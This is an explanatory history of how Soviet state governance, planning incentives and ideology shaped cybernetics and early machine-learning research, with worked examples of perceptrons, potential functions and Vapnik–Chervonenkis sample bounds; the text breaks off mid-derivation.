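# How state governance shaped the fate of Soviet cybernetics and neural network research

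## How Soviet science was governed, and what counts as lasting capability

Soviet cybernetics was the body of research on control, computing and automatic decision-making that the Soviet Union built up from the mid-1950s. The name comes from the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1948 defined the field as "the science of control and communication in the animal and the machine" (quoted in Kurek, *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*). A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off. Western researchers had largely dropped the word by the mid-1960s, but in the Soviet Union it came to cover most work on computers and on what people now call artificial intelligence (AI).

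Some of that work was as good as any in the world. In 1968, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in Moscow announced the first results of a theory of when a machine can learn reliably from examples. The same year, Alexey Ivakhnenko in Kyiv published a way to train networks with several layers, which few researchers anywhere then knew how to do. American officials had already begun to worry about where such research might lead. In 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, warned that by 1970 the Soviet Union might be running whole complexes of industries with "self-teaching computers", as Kurek recounts.

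Cocks observed in *Science Policy*, a 1980 report for the US National Science Foundation, that Soviet officials who planned and evaluated research still mostly used the abacus rather than the computer. *The Implementation and Integration of Innovations in Soviet-Type Economies* (Schroeder, 1989) cites a 1977 study of eight technologies by a group in Birmingham, England. The study found that the Soviet lag behind the West had changed little overall but had clearly widened in computers, electronics and advanced chemicals. By 1990 the Soviet Union had neither a competitive computer industry nor a research base in learning machines to match the American one.

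### Learning machines and the perceptron

A learning machine is a device or program that improves its decisions from examples instead of following fixed rules. Soviet researchers mostly worked on pattern recognition, sorting inputs such as images or measurements into classes. The perceptron, which the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised in the late 1950s, prompted much of this work in both the Soviet Union and the United States.

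A perceptron takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each point in an image, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results. It assigns the input to one class if the total is above zero and to the other if it is below. It is trained on examples whose class is already known. If its answer is right, the weights stay the same. If its answer is wrong because the total was too low, it adds the example's numbers to the weights, and if the total was too high, it subtracts them.

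Suppose the weights are −1 and 1, and the machine is given the example (2, 1), which belongs in the "above zero" class. The total is −2 + 1 = −1, which is wrong. Adding the example to the weights gives 1 and 2, and the total becomes 2 + 2 = 4, which is right. Correcting the weights for one example can make them wrong for another, so the machine has to go through the whole set many times. Mathematicians proved in the early 1960s that if some choice of weights separates the two classes perfectly, the procedure will find such a choice after a finite number of corrections.

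Often no choice of weights lets a perceptron sort every example correctly. With two inputs, it can separate classes only with a straight line, and no straight line separates the cases where exactly one of two switches is on from the rest. Several layers of perceptrons can separate them, but Rosenblatt's correction rule doesn't specify how to adjust the inner layers. A machine that sorts its training examples perfectly may also fail on the next image. Ivakhnenko worked on how to train the layers, while Vapnik and Chervonenkis studied how many examples a machine needs to sort new cases reliably.

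### Who decided what

A mathematician needed little from the state beyond a salary and a library, but running a learning machine on real images also required computer time, components and eventually a factory. In the Soviet Union, different bodies controlled these resources.

The Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, set national priorities. The Secretariat of the party's Central Committee made day-to-day decisions and could intervene in any ministry, and party bodies screened every major appointment in a scientific institute. The government, the Council of Ministers, ranked below the party and worked through specialised agencies. Gosplan, the planning agency, wrote the production plans and decided how new technology would enter them. A separate agency, Gossnab, allocated materials and equipment. The State Committee for Science and Technology (GKNT) listed the most important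 research problems and was responsible for coordinating everyone who worked on them.

The research itself went on in separate networks, each with its own plans, money and rewards. Cocks gives these shares for the 1970s:

| Network | Main work | Share of scientific workers | Share of official science budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academies of sciences | Basic research | 9% | 8% |
| Branch ministries, each running one industry | Applied research, design, development | 58% | 80% |
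| Universities and other higher schools | Teaching, some research | 28% | 9% |
| Factories and other production units | Production | 3% | 2% |

The last row matters most for what follows. Almost no scientists worked where the products were made. Even within a single ministry, the research institute, the design bureau and the factory usually reported to different offices. The Academy of Sciences, which ran the leading institutes for basic research, was even further removed from production.

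Scientific careers also depended on VAK, the Supreme Certifying Commission, which had to confirm every higher degree and could revoke one. This power affected the lives of Jewish scientists, including Vapnik.

Cocks argues that central control was never as tight as it looked on paper, or as many Western observers believed. In 1972 nearly 140 ministries had their own research establishments. GKNT could order an institute to stop redundant work, and it held part of the money for projects involving more than one ministry. But it regularly had to seek the consent of the ministries it was coordinating, and they sometimes ignored it. Its full committee of about 70 met once or twice a year.

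Military customers had more power than civilian ones. *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (Alexander, 1982) describes nine ministries that produced weapons and their components, including the Ministry of Radio Industry, which made computers, and the Ministry of Electronics Industry, which made integrated circuits. Both also made civilian goods, but a civilian laboratory that wanted better machines asked ministries whose first duty was to the armed forces. Civilian science had nothing comparable to the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw these ministries and made legally binding decisions on tasks, funding and deadlines for all parties.

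The dates below for the administration of science come from Cocks and Schroeder, and those for cybernetics up to 1955 come from Peters's *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (2012).

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1948 | Wiener publishes *Cybernetics* |
| 1949 | Soviet planners draw up the first annual plan for introducing new technology |
| 1950 | The Soviet press begins to attack cybernetics |
| 1953 | Stalin dies |
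| 1955 | Public efforts to rehabilitate cybernetics begin |
| 1956 | State plans start to include research assignments |
| 1961 | The government creates a State Committee for Coordination of Scientific Research |
| 1965 | GKNT replaces that committee; a general economic reform begins |
| 1967 | Targets for computers and management information systems enter the annual plan |
| 1968 | Vapnik and Chervonenkis, and separately Ivakhnenko, publish their first results |
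| 1973 | The Council of Ministers tells industrial ministries to group factories and research institutes into associations |
| 1979 | Another reform of planning and incentives |
| 1991 | The Soviet Union dissolves |

### Why a factory manager lost by introducing a new product

By the 1970s economists had largely conceded that a planned economy could grow, but it was less clear whether one could generate new technology. Berliner's 1976 book *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* examines this question, and most later accounts draw on it. Schroeder describes the manager's position, based on Berliner's work.

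A manager's bonus depended on meeting the plan's output target, which officials checked every month, quarter and year. Meeting the target earned a good bonus and exceeding it added only a little, but a small shortfall cost the manager most of the bonus. Suppose a factory has a target of 1,000 units a month, which it meets by making 40 a day for 25 days. Installing a new process stops the line for three days, so output that month falls to 880 and the manager loses the bonus. Suppose the new process then works well and output reaches 1,100. Planners set targets from past results, a practice economists call the ratchet, so next year's target becomes 1,100 and the manager is again only meeting the target, with less slack than before.

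Macroresilience's *Invention Is Not The Same As Innovation* (2013), an economics blog post, reports Berliner's estimate that a coal-mine director could earn up to 150 per cent of base salary for beating the output target by 5 per cent. This rule is more generous than the one Schroeder describes, but both rewarded making more of the existing product. Bonuses for innovation, by contrast, were capped at 1,200 rubles a year per person, according to Cocks, and only innovations already in the plan qualified.

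Prices made things worse because an old product often earned more than a truly new one. The old product kept the price officials had set when it was new, even though mass production had since lowered its cost, while the new one was priced at cost plus a set markup. It therefore made sense for a factory to alter an old machine slightly, register it as new and charge a higher price. A new product might also need materials outside the factory's usual allotment, which might not arrive.

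Factories that did not innovate faced hardly any risk. Customers had to take what the plan assigned them, and the state covered factories' losses, which the Hungarian economist János Kornai called the "soft budget constraint". Factories lacked what Berliner called the "invisible foot", the pressure that competition puts on firms that fall behind.

Soviet economists and leaders knew this. Liberman's *Improve Economic Management and Planning* (1962) proposed tying bonuses to profit and allowing temporarily higher prices for new products. The government changed the rules repeatedly from 1965 on, but in 1971 the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, still complained that enterprises shied away from innovation as the devil does from incense. In 1980 Cocks judged that the special bonuses for new technology usually did not make up for the ordinary bonuses a manager lost by trying it.

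Berliner, in a passage quoted by Cocks (1978), blamed organisation as well as incentives, above all the separation of research establishments from the enterprises that had to introduce their results. Kornai's *Innovation and Dynamism* makes a broader claim, that capitalism produced every revolutionary new civilian product and socialism produced at most new military ones. This fits the record of Soviet computer products well, but it is less useful for explaining the timing, or why some fields fared worse than others, because the same incentives applied to tractors and computers. For a factory, a program that sorted ore samples or read documents was another new process that could disrupt the monthly plan.

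### Governance quality and lasting capability

Governance quality means how well a state's institutions set goals, share information, allocate resources, settle disputes between agencies and treat people by known rules. It is distinct from political freedom and from the degree of central control. A state can do some of these things well and others badly, and its performance on any one of them can vary by domain. The Military-Industrial Commission could settle disputes between ministries, for example, while GKNT often could not. The country also had a central institute for collecting technical knowledge from abroad, but by Schroeder's account the material often reached its users too late to be of use.

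It would be circular to call a state badly governed because its computer industry failed, and then to blame the failure on bad governance. Each part of governance needs evidence independent of that outcome, such as who could overrule whom, how long an approval took, and whether a scientist could find out why a commission had refused a degree. Published governance indices are little help for the Soviet period. The World Bank's, for example, begin only in 1996.

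Lasting capability is a country's continuing ability to build, run and improve working systems. The signs of it are systems in regular use, not just demonstrations, running on hardware the country can make or reliably buy; younger researchers who can carry on when the founders retire or leave; and users outside the laboratory who would complain if the system stopped. Even an important theorem meets none of these conditions by itself. Lasting capability does not require frontier capability, which means being the best in the world, because a country can keep sound systems running for decades while remaining some years behind the leaders.

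### Four explanations and a rival

The timing of the Soviet lag in computing is evidence against ideology as the main cause, although that is the explanation most people think of first. The Soviet press denounced cybernetics as a pseudoscience in the early 1950s, but by 1964, as Peters recounts, the field was flourishing with official approval, and the computer gap kept widening afterwards. If ideology had been the main cause, research should have suffered during the attacks and recovered when they stopped, and the fields the party attacked hardest should have ended up furthest behind. Peters also cites the historian Loren Graham, who compared the Stalin and Khrushchev years and found that the health of Soviet science followed funding more than intellectual freedom. Graham's finding concerns the sciences as a whole, however, and a long ban on one subject, as happened with genetics, could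 still do lasting damage to it.

If secrecy held research back, closed military institutes would have had machines and methods that civilian researchers lacked, and different groups would have solved the same problem without knowing of each other. This could certainly have happened, since about three-quarters of research and development money came through the defence ministries before 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Research and Development in Russia*. Cocks found that this spending produced little civilian spin-off. But if the military's own computers were also well behind American ones, secrecy can explain only part of the lag.

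If institutions, meaning the planning rules and divided ministries described above, held the research back, good papers and working prototypes should appear regularly and then stall at the handover to a factory or at the border between two ministries. Projects should stall at the same points in fields with no ideological trouble and no secrets, and those with one powerful customer should get past these points more often. A learning-machine project that failed despite having a willing factory and a single boss would be evidence against this explanation.

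Dates are the main evidence for whether emigration caused a group's decline. If the group worked well until its leading members left, and then lost its students and projects, that supports emigration as a cause. If the work had already stalled, their departure looks more like a result of the failure, though it could still have removed people who might have revived the field later.

The Soviet Union was also poorer than the West. By Schroeder's figures, output per worker in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe together was about half that of the major Western economies in 1987, down from 56 per cent in 1960. Poverty is therefore a rival to all of these explanations, but Schroeder rejects it as the main cause of the technological lag because the Soviet state devoted a large share of its income to research. Cocks puts official science spending at 4.8 per cent of national income in 1975, against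 an American peak of 2.5 per cent of national product in 1965. This comparison overstates the Soviet share, because Soviet national income left out many services. The defence ministries also took most of the money.

Poverty also fits the central puzzle better than critics of that explanation tend to allow. Mathematics costs far less than chip factories, so a poor country with good schools might well produce first-rate learning theory and second-rate computers under any system of government. Distinguishing the poverty explanation from the institutional one requires evidence about how the Soviet Union used the resources it had. If money was the only thing lacking, people should have used their few computers heavily and shared them. Machines that stood idle, or that two ministries built separately for the same purpose, would support the institutional explanation. So would a country of similar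 income that built a computer industry in the same decades.

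## The campaign against cybernetics and its reversal, 1950–1964

The belief that ideology ruined Soviet computing rests mostly on a press campaign that began in May 1950. That January, the cover of the American magazine *Time* had shown a new computer, the Harvard Mark III, drawn in naval uniform, with the line "Can Man Build a Superman?" Boris Agapov, science editor of the Moscow *Literary Gazette*, replied with an article mocking capitalists who dreamed of replacing workers and soldiers with obedient robots. The historian Slava Gerovitch explains in Nautilus that Soviet journalists had to fill a quota of anti-American propaganda, and the cover suited that purpose. Agapov had not read Wiener's *Cybernetics*. According to Peters, Agapov told his readers little about Wiener except that he was old, "very fleshy" and smoked cigars.

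Other writers took the article as a signal from the authorities. Libraries withdrew Wiener's book from general use, so the critics mostly borrowed from one another. The psychologist Mikhail Yaroshevsky published attacks in 1951 and 1952 that drew largely on Agapov. Wiener had meant to criticize capitalism when he warned that computers would devalue the human brain as the industrial revolution had devalued the human arm. Yaroshevsky wrote that people who thought this way wanted to exterminate most of humanity.

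Alexander Sergeev, in T-invariant's *How the USSR missed the IT revolution*, thinks Yaroshevsky more likely believed what he wrote than wrote it to protect himself. Yaroshevsky had reason to be afraid, since the police had arrested him in 1938 and tortured him into a false confession. But he had also given up his Moscow posts and moved to Tajikistan rather than inform on his teacher, which suggests that he did not readily compromise himself for safety.

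Philosophers joined the campaign. In 1953 the journal *Questions of Philosophy* printed "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?", signed "Materialist", and in 1954 a standard dictionary of philosophy called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience". The official philosophy, dialectical materialism, held that everything is matter but that life, thought and society have qualities that simpler forms of matter lack. Critics accused cybernetics of two opposite errors. They called it "idealist" because Wiener treated information as something other than matter, and "mechanistic" because he compared brains and societies with machines.

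Historians have found no evidence that Stalin directed any of this. Krushanov (2021), in *Towards the history of cybernetics in the USSR*, goes further and denies that philosophers persecuted cybernetics at all. He argues that nobody could have ordered a national campaign after Stalin died in March 1953, and that the "Materialist" article was probably the idea of a new editor who wanted to make his mark. That may be right about 1953, but it doesn't explain the attacks of 1950 to 1952. Krushanov also repeats a rumour, from an unnamed source, that the computer engineer Ekaterina Shkabara wrote the dictionary entry. Shkabara did take part in the campaign, however. Kurek reports that she and a colleague, both builders of the first Soviet computer, published denunciations of Wiener while praising their own work.

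### Computing under other names

The critics objected to comparing people with machines but accepted the machines themselves, and several praised the computer as a real technical achievement. The government had ordered two large computers in a secret decree of January 1950, the same month as the *Time* cover.

*‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War* (Gerovitch, 2001) describes scientists caught between two official slogans, "overtake and surpass" Western science and "criticize and destroy" it. Computer specialists resolved the conflict by giving up Wiener's philosophy and keeping the mathematics. They wrote "storage" instead of "memory" and "data" instead of "information". When they translated *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory by the American engineer Claude Shannon, the editor renamed it "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission".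 In his preface, he condemned cybernetics as a pseudoscience and then praised Shannon's theory for its great scientific and practical importance.

Specialists had presented the computer as a giant calculator. This worked well for technical literature. Most Western books on computing appeared in Russian within two years of the original, while Wiener's *Cybernetics* took ten. The greater harm was that this image kept the computer away from biologists, economists and sociologists, which limited its uses.

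A few engineers in the Moscow laboratory of the computer designer Isaak Bruk wanted to use computers more widely. Researchers there had read one of the few English copies of Wiener's book that circulated among Soviet specialists. In 1954 one of the engineers, Nikolai Matiukhin, proposed using computers for economic planning, as American businesses already used them for their own affairs. The first Soviet attempts to do this came only in the late 1950s.

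Gerovitch attributes the delay only partly to ideology. Weapons calculations took nearly all the available machine time, and he judges that secrecy and clearance rules shut out civilian users even more effectively than the ideological dispute did. Matiukhin's career fits this account. Ideologues did not stop him, but in 1957 he joined an air defence project and went on to design military computers.

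### Why genetics suffered more

The campaign against genetics shows what such a campaign could do with the state's full support. In July 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who believed that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life, denounced genetics in a speech that Stalin had edited by hand. Lysenko's supporters then took control of Soviet biology.

Sergeev points out that Lysenko's followers were biologists competing with geneticists for posts and influence, whereas the attacks on cybernetics came from outside the field, and no rival school of computing stood to gain from them. The two fields also differed in military value. Physics helps to separate these factors because it had rival factions but was also useful to the military. Physicists at Moscow University attacked relativity and quantum mechanics on ideological grounds, and in 1949 their opponents at the Academy of Sciences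 reportedly stopped them by pointing out that the atomic bomb depended on these theories. A field with internal rivals could therefore survive if the armed forces needed it. The historian Nikolai Krementsov, whom Gerovitch cites, suggests that an arms race in biological weapons might have saved the geneticists and doomed the physicists. Others give more credit to the physicists' political skill or to luck.

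### The 1955 article and official approval

The reversal began when Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, found Wiener's book in the secret library of a computer design bureau in the early 1950s and decided it was serious science. He drafted an article explaining it and recruited two mathematicians as co-authors: his former teacher Alexey Lyapunov, and Sergei Sobolev, whose senior post in the atomic weapons programme protected all three.

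According to Peters, the editors of *Questions of Philosophy* agreed to print the article if the party gave permission. Party officials told Kitov and Lyapunov that the attitude to cybernetics had to change, but gradually, and advised them to give public lectures first. They lectured through 1953 and 1954. Some party officials had thus already accepted the need for change when the dictionary called cybernetics a pseudoscience.

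The article appeared in August 1955, and Flores (2022) published an English translation in *Soviet Cybernetics*. Much of the article is a technical introduction. It defines the amount of information in a message as the base-2 logarithm of the number of equally likely messages the source could have sent, so a choice among eight carries three bits. It also explains feedback, the principle behind the thermostat. Before Rosenblatt devised the perceptron, the article described a computer that could learn a response, reacting more reliably the more often it received a signal and forgetting the response if the signal stopped.

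Gerovitch, in Nautilus, sums up their defence as a claim that cybernetics worked and must therefore be ideologically correct. But they also made a philosophical argument, calling the electronic modelling of the nervous system "profoundly materialistic". They accused the philosophers of condemning a subject they had not studied, and suggested that reactionaries abroad might have deliberately spread false interpretations of cybernetics to hold back Soviet science.

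A second article in the same issue, by the philosopher Ernest Kolman, defended cybernetics, although Kolman had a long record of attacking mathematicians for ideological errors. In a lecture the year before, he had argued that the West would hardly pay for institutes, journals and congresses on cybernetics if it were nonsense, since there were cheaper ways to make propaganda.

Official support followed quickly. In 1959 the Academy of Sciences set up a Scientific Council on Cybernetics under Aksel Berg, an admiral and radio engineer who had been deputy minister of defence. The Communist Party's 1961 programme named cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism, and Khrushchev called for its use in production, planning, accounting and management. Berg's council began a series of volumes, *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*.

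Many scientists could now protect their work by calling it cybernetics. Geneticists worked on "biological cybernetics" and mathematical economists on "economic cybernetics". Baltic Worlds' *The cybernetics scare and the origins of the internet* describes a movement that overturned the old ideological objections to mathematical methods in one discipline after another.

### Could a machine think?

Kitov and his co-authors had insisted that machines "certainly never will replace the human brain". Once cybernetics was respectable again, Soviet writers could argue in public about whether that was true.

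Andrey Kolmogorov, a leading mathematician, took the boldest position in a 1961 lecture, "Automata and Life", arguing that scientists could in principle model the human mind because what matters is how a system works, not what it is made of. He argued that a system with very many parts, each doing only arithmetic, could acquire qualities that none of the parts had. He doubted that existing machines could think or write poetry, but he did not accept a machine's lack of "dialectic" as a reason to stop asking whether machines could do so.

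The same year Anatoly Dneprov, an engineer who wrote science fiction, published the story "The Game". In it, 1,400 young mathematicians gather in a stadium and pass zeros and ones to each other for several hours according to fixed rules. The organiser then reveals that they have translated a Portuguese phrase into Russian. None of them knew what they were doing, and the organiser concludes that a computer, whose parts understand even less, cannot think. The American philosopher John Searle published a very similar argument, the "Chinese room", in 1980.

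The story shows that no participant understood the translation, but not whether the stadium as a whole did. Dneprov's conclusion follows only if a system cannot understand what its parts do not. Kolmogorov denied this in his remark about large systems, and a single nerve cell presumably understands nothing either, although a brain does.

Evald Ilyenkov, an unorthodox Marxist philosopher, objected on different grounds in 1966. He thought that intelligence comes from what generations of people have made and done together, so it was a mistake to look for it inside a single machine, or even a single brain. He saw the problem of man and machine as a problem of relations between people, who use machines in dealing with each other. He later added that computers exclude contradictions, whereas human thought develops through them. His first objection is the stronger, though it does not settle what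 would follow if machines took part in that shared activity.

Kirtchik finds in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* that scientists, as well as party philosophers, rejected the likeness of mind and machine. This differs from the familiar history, in which open-minded scientists opposed the philosophers. The scientists repeatedly argued that machines calculate while people create, and that human thinking is social. In a secret 1952 report, Sergei Lebedev, who designed the first Soviet computer, and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh had called comparisons with the brain "totally absurd".

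Statements made under Stalin, even in secret reports, are poor evidence of what anyone believed, because officials read them. The view that machines could not think outlasted the political pressure, which is better evidence that people sincerely held it. Kolmogorov could argue for thinking machines in public in 1961, yet Germogen Pospelov, who led the official AI programme, still maintained in the 1980s that a computer had no intellect of its own. This view did not rule out research on learning machines. Kitov and his co-authors had described one in the same article in which they denied that machines could replace the brain.

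### Did ideology kill Soviet AI?

The campaign against cybernetics came too early to have destroyed much Soviet AI research. The attacks peaked from 1950 to 1954, several years before the perceptron. Soviet work on learning machines developed while cybernetics was in favour, and Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Ivakhnenko published their main early results seven years after the party endorsed it. The CIA concluded in 1964 that doctrine was not holding the research back. The popular claim that the authorities banned cybernetics in the 1950s still circulates, and Krushanov quotes a Russian newspaper that made it in passing in 2019.

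Sergeev makes a more careful argument. He accepts that the attacks did not affect particular machines, but argues that they discouraged people from thinking about where computing might lead. In his account, engineers solved the immediate technical problems, but enthusiasm for cybernetics arrived only after it had faded in the West, and the country was late to develop a software industry. It is plausible that the attacks discouraged such thinking, given how long economic uses took to appear. But the recovery was fast. By 1959, Kitov, four years after his article, was proposing a national computer network for civilian use, and Peters believes he was the first person anywhere to do so. The attacks therefore do not fully explain the later weakness in software.

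Peters regards the episode as normal Soviet politics. In the same years ideologues attacked resonance theory in chemistry, structural linguistics and the psychology of Lev Vygotsky in much the same phrases. Shilov (2014), in *Reefs of Myths*, notes that Soviet literature politely called such campaigns "discussions". Both sides followed familiar rituals, and the defenders of cybernetics won by accusing their critics of helping the enemy. On this view the campaign had more to do with anti-Americanism than with the content of Wiener's book. The campaign is also harder to blame for the computer lag, because physicists faced similar attacks and still did work in those years that later won Nobel Prizes.

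### Cybernetics as a slogan

Once official favour brought protection and funds, researchers in almost every field had a reason to call their work cybernetics. Berg's council came to recognise "geological", "agricultural" and "legal" cybernetics, and in July 1962 Berg proposed reorganising the council to cover "practically all of Soviet science". Many of the council's researchers received the plan coldly, according to the encyclopedia entry *Cybernetics in the Soviet Union*.

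The leading figures in Soviet cybernetics could not agree on what it was. Kolmogorov based his definition on information, Lyapunov on set theory, and others on probability or logic. In 1964 the information theorist Igor Poletaev complained that cybernetics was turning into a "science of sciences" with no subject of its own. The biologist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky jokingly used the word to mean confusion, calling it "a complete cybernetics" when he put a letter in the wrong envelope.

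According to the publisher's summary of Gerovitch's *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, cybernetics had changed from a movement for reforming Soviet science into a shallow fashion by the end of the 1960s. Officials could adopt its language without changing how they worked. When the government pushed computers into economic management in the 1970s, each ministry built its own incompatible system and did not share its information. Gerovitch reports in Nautilus that the number of documents circulating in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. Computers did not prevent this increase, though they cannot have caused all of it.

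The damage is easier to find in management than in research. According to Kirtchik, pattern recognition and statistical learning were among the new fields that became established under the name of cybernetics from the late 1950s.

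## The theory of machine learning at Moscow's Institute of Control Sciences

In the early 1960s, Moscow's Institute of Automation and Remote Control, which later became the Institute of Control Sciences, housed three rival approaches to machine learning. It belonged to the Academy of Sciences, and the engineer Vadim Trapeznikov directed it from 1951 to 1987. Vovk, Papadopoulos and Gammerman (2015) write in *Measures of Complexity*, a volume in Chervonenkis's honour, that he encouraged competition within and between its laboratories. They add that he fought antisemitism in the 1950s and 1960s, which mattered because several of his best researchers were Jewish.

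### Rival laboratories

Mark Aizerman, a control theorist, led the first laboratory at the institute to study pattern recognition. Trapeznikov then let Aleksandr Lerner's laboratory study it too, as a counterweight (Gammerman and Vovk, 2015, *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography*). Yakov Tsypkin, another control theorist, developed a third approach. GKNT, the state committee for science, later had the power to stop redundant research, but Trapeznikov had deliberately created this redundancy at the institute.

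Vapnik and Chervonenkis joined Lerner's laboratory. Chervonenkis had studied at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, which placed its students in working laboratories, and had heard Aizerman lecture there on cybernetics. His first job after graduating in 1961 was to build a light organ for a Soviet trade fair in London. Vapnik came from Tashkent, where Lerner heard of him on a business trip. Lerner agreed to take him to Moscow for a doctorate, after which Vapnik was supposed to go home and strengthen research in Uzbekistan. The two began working together in autumn 1962, and colleagues used to say that Vapnik invented things and Chervonenkis proved them.

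The armed forces' demand for machines that could recognize images motivated the institute's early work, according to the conference abstract *From the United States to the Soviet Union and Back Again* (2018). The researchers still published their theory in open journals, which American publishers translated into English. Secrecy therefore did little to hold back this part of Soviet machine learning.

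### Potential functions

An image of 100 dots is a list of 100 numbers, which mathematicians can treat as a point in 100-dimensional space. Emmanuil Braverman, who joined Aizerman as a doctoral student in 1960, proposed that images of the same kind lie close together in this space. He called this the compactness hypothesis. Colleagues argued heatedly about it in 1961 and 1962, according to the Institute of Control Sciences' biographical page *Emmanuil M. Braverman*.

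Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr (1964), in *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition*, turned the same geometric picture into a learning method. Each stored example acts like an electric charge, positive for one class and negative for the other, whose influence fades with distance. To classify a new point, the machine adds up the influences of all the charges and assigns the class by the sign of the total. During training, it adds a charge only for an example it misclassifies.

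This method can solve the two-switch problem, which a single perceptron cannot. In this example, a charge at distance d has influence 1/(1 + d²), and the positive class is the cases where exactly one switch is on. The machine starts with no charges and treats a total of zero as a mistake.

- At (0, 0) the total is 0, so the machine places a negative charge there.
- At (0, 1) the total is −1/2, which is wrong, so it places a positive charge.
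- At (1, 0) the total is −1/2 + 1/3 = −1/6, which is wrong, so it places another positive charge.
- At (1, 1) the total is −1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2/3, which is wrong, so it places a negative charge.

All four answers are now right, because the total is 1/3 at both positive points and −1/3 at both negative ones.

Aizerman and his colleagues proved that, under an assumption about the boundary between the classes, the procedure needs only a finite number of corrections. They also proved that the perceptron is a special case, in which the influence of one point on another is their scalar product, the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. The total at a new point then equals what a perceptron computes, because a perceptron's weights are the sum of the examples it misclassified, each with a plus or minus sign.

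Researchers now call an influence function of this kind a kernel. Many kernels are equivalent to scalar products of longer lists of numbers. For example, squaring the scalar product of two lists of 100 numbers gives the same result as expanding each list into all 5,050 products of pairs of its numbers, suitably scaled, and taking the scalar product of the expanded lists. A machine with this kernel can therefore draw curved boundaries without computing the expanded lists.

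A second paper, *Probability problem of pattern recognition learning and potential functions method* (Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr, 1964), covered cases where the classes overlap. The machine it describes estimates how likely an input is to belong to each class. Western readers soon noticed the group. A 1964 book by Braverman and Alexander Arkadev appeared in German in 1966 and in English in 1967, and the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division issued a translation on the subject in 1966.

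### Tsypkin's general scheme

Tsypkin looked for a common structure behind the growing number of learning algorithms. Fradkov (2020), in *Early History of Machine Learning*, credits him with the first unified treatment. Let w be the machine's weights, x an example, and Q(x, w) a measure of how badly the machine does on that example. The goal is to find the weights that minimize the average of Q over all possible examples.

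Nobody can calculate that average without knowing how often each kind of example occurs. Tsypkin's answer was to correct the weights a little after every example:

new w = old w − γ × (slope of Q at the current example)

The step size γ has to shrink as training proceeds. The sum of the steps must be infinite, so that the machine can reach the best weights from any starting point, but the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the random errors of single examples average out. Setting γ = 1/n at the nth example meets both conditions. Statisticians had already proved that such procedures converge, and Tsypkin showed that many published learning algorithms followed from different choices of Q. Engineers now train neural networks with versions of this procedure, called stochastic gradient descent.

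Tsypkin's theorems guaranteed that a machine would eventually learn but did not specify how many examples it would need. Chervonenkis complained in his memoir, *Chervonenkis's Recollections* (2015), that Aizerman's group also cared only about whether learning converged, not how fast. He and Vapnik focused on the speed of convergence.

### The generalized portrait

They first needed a learning method of their own. Vapnik and Lerner published the idea of a "generalized portrait" in 1963, and in 1964 Vapnik and Chervonenkis made it a precise optimization problem. They scaled every example to length 1, so that the scalar product of two examples measures how similar they are. The portrait φ of a class is also a list of length 1. It must satisfy two conditions for some threshold c:

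- the scalar product of φ with every example in the class is at least c
- the scalar product of φ with every example outside the class is at most c

Of the portraits that meet these conditions, the method uses the one with the largest c, which resembles the least typical member of the class as closely as possible.

Suppose the examples are points on a circle, with class members at 20, 45 and 60 degrees and one outsider at 120 degrees. The best portrait lies at 40 degrees, halfway between the outermost members, and c is the cosine of 20 degrees, or about 0.94. The outsider's score is only 0.17. Removing the example at 45 degrees would change nothing, because the examples at 20 and 60 degrees alone determine the answer. Vapnik and Chervonenkis called such examples marginal vectors, now known as support vectors, and proved that the portrait is always a weighted sum of these vectors.

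In 1962 the institute had only analogue computers, which represent numbers as voltages, and entering data meant adjusting resistors one by one. This led Vapnik and Chervonenkis to another discovery: they could rewrite the problem so that the examples appeared in it only through their scalar products, which they worked out by hand or on calculators. For ten images of 100 dots each, they would have to enter 55 scalar products instead of 1,000 raw numbers. Digital computers arrived in 1964, and the reformulation lost most of its appeal for decades.

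By 1973 they had a second version, the optimal separating hyperplane, a flat boundary as far as possible from both classes. Boris Kozinets at Leningrad University had already published a simple algorithm in 1964 that converged to the same kind of boundary while processing one example at a time. Fradkov, himself a St Petersburg mathematician, points out that the Moscow paper became widely known because it was translated into English.

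### How many examples are enough?

A machine that sorts all its training examples correctly may still get new ones wrong, and its user would like to know how often. Vapnik and Chervonenkis treated learning as a choice from a list of possible rules, an idea they took from the Moscow biophysicist Mikhail Bongard. The machine rejects each rule that gets a training example wrong, then uses any rule that remains.

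They first tried an approach without probability. They hoped a good teacher could single out the right rule with very few examples, much as a few weighings can find one counterfeit coin among many. A simple counterexample with 999 objects and 1,000 rules ruled this out. Each of the first 999 rules gives "yes" for a different object and "no" for the rest, while the last gives "no" for every object. If the last rule is the right one, each example eliminates only one other rule, so the teacher has to show all 999 objects.

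In March 1963 they changed the problem in two ways. Examples now came at random, from a source that stayed the same but that nobody needed to know. The machine also no longer had to find the exact rule, only one that was seldom wrong. The result uses four quantities:

- N is the number of rules on the list, one of which is correct.
- l is the number of training examples.
- κ (kappa) is the highest error rate on new cases that the user will accept.
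- η (eta) is the highest acceptable probability of ending up with a rule worse than that.

Call a rule bad if its error rate is above κ. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability below 1 − κ, and all l examples right with probability below (1 − κ)^l. There are fewer than N bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them survives is below N(1 − κ)^l. The user wants this to be at most η:

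N(1 − κ)^l ≤ η

Taking natural logarithms and rearranging gives

l ≥ (ln N − ln η) / (−ln(1 − κ))

Since −ln(1 − κ) is never smaller than κ, it is enough to have

l ≥ (ln N − ln η) / κ

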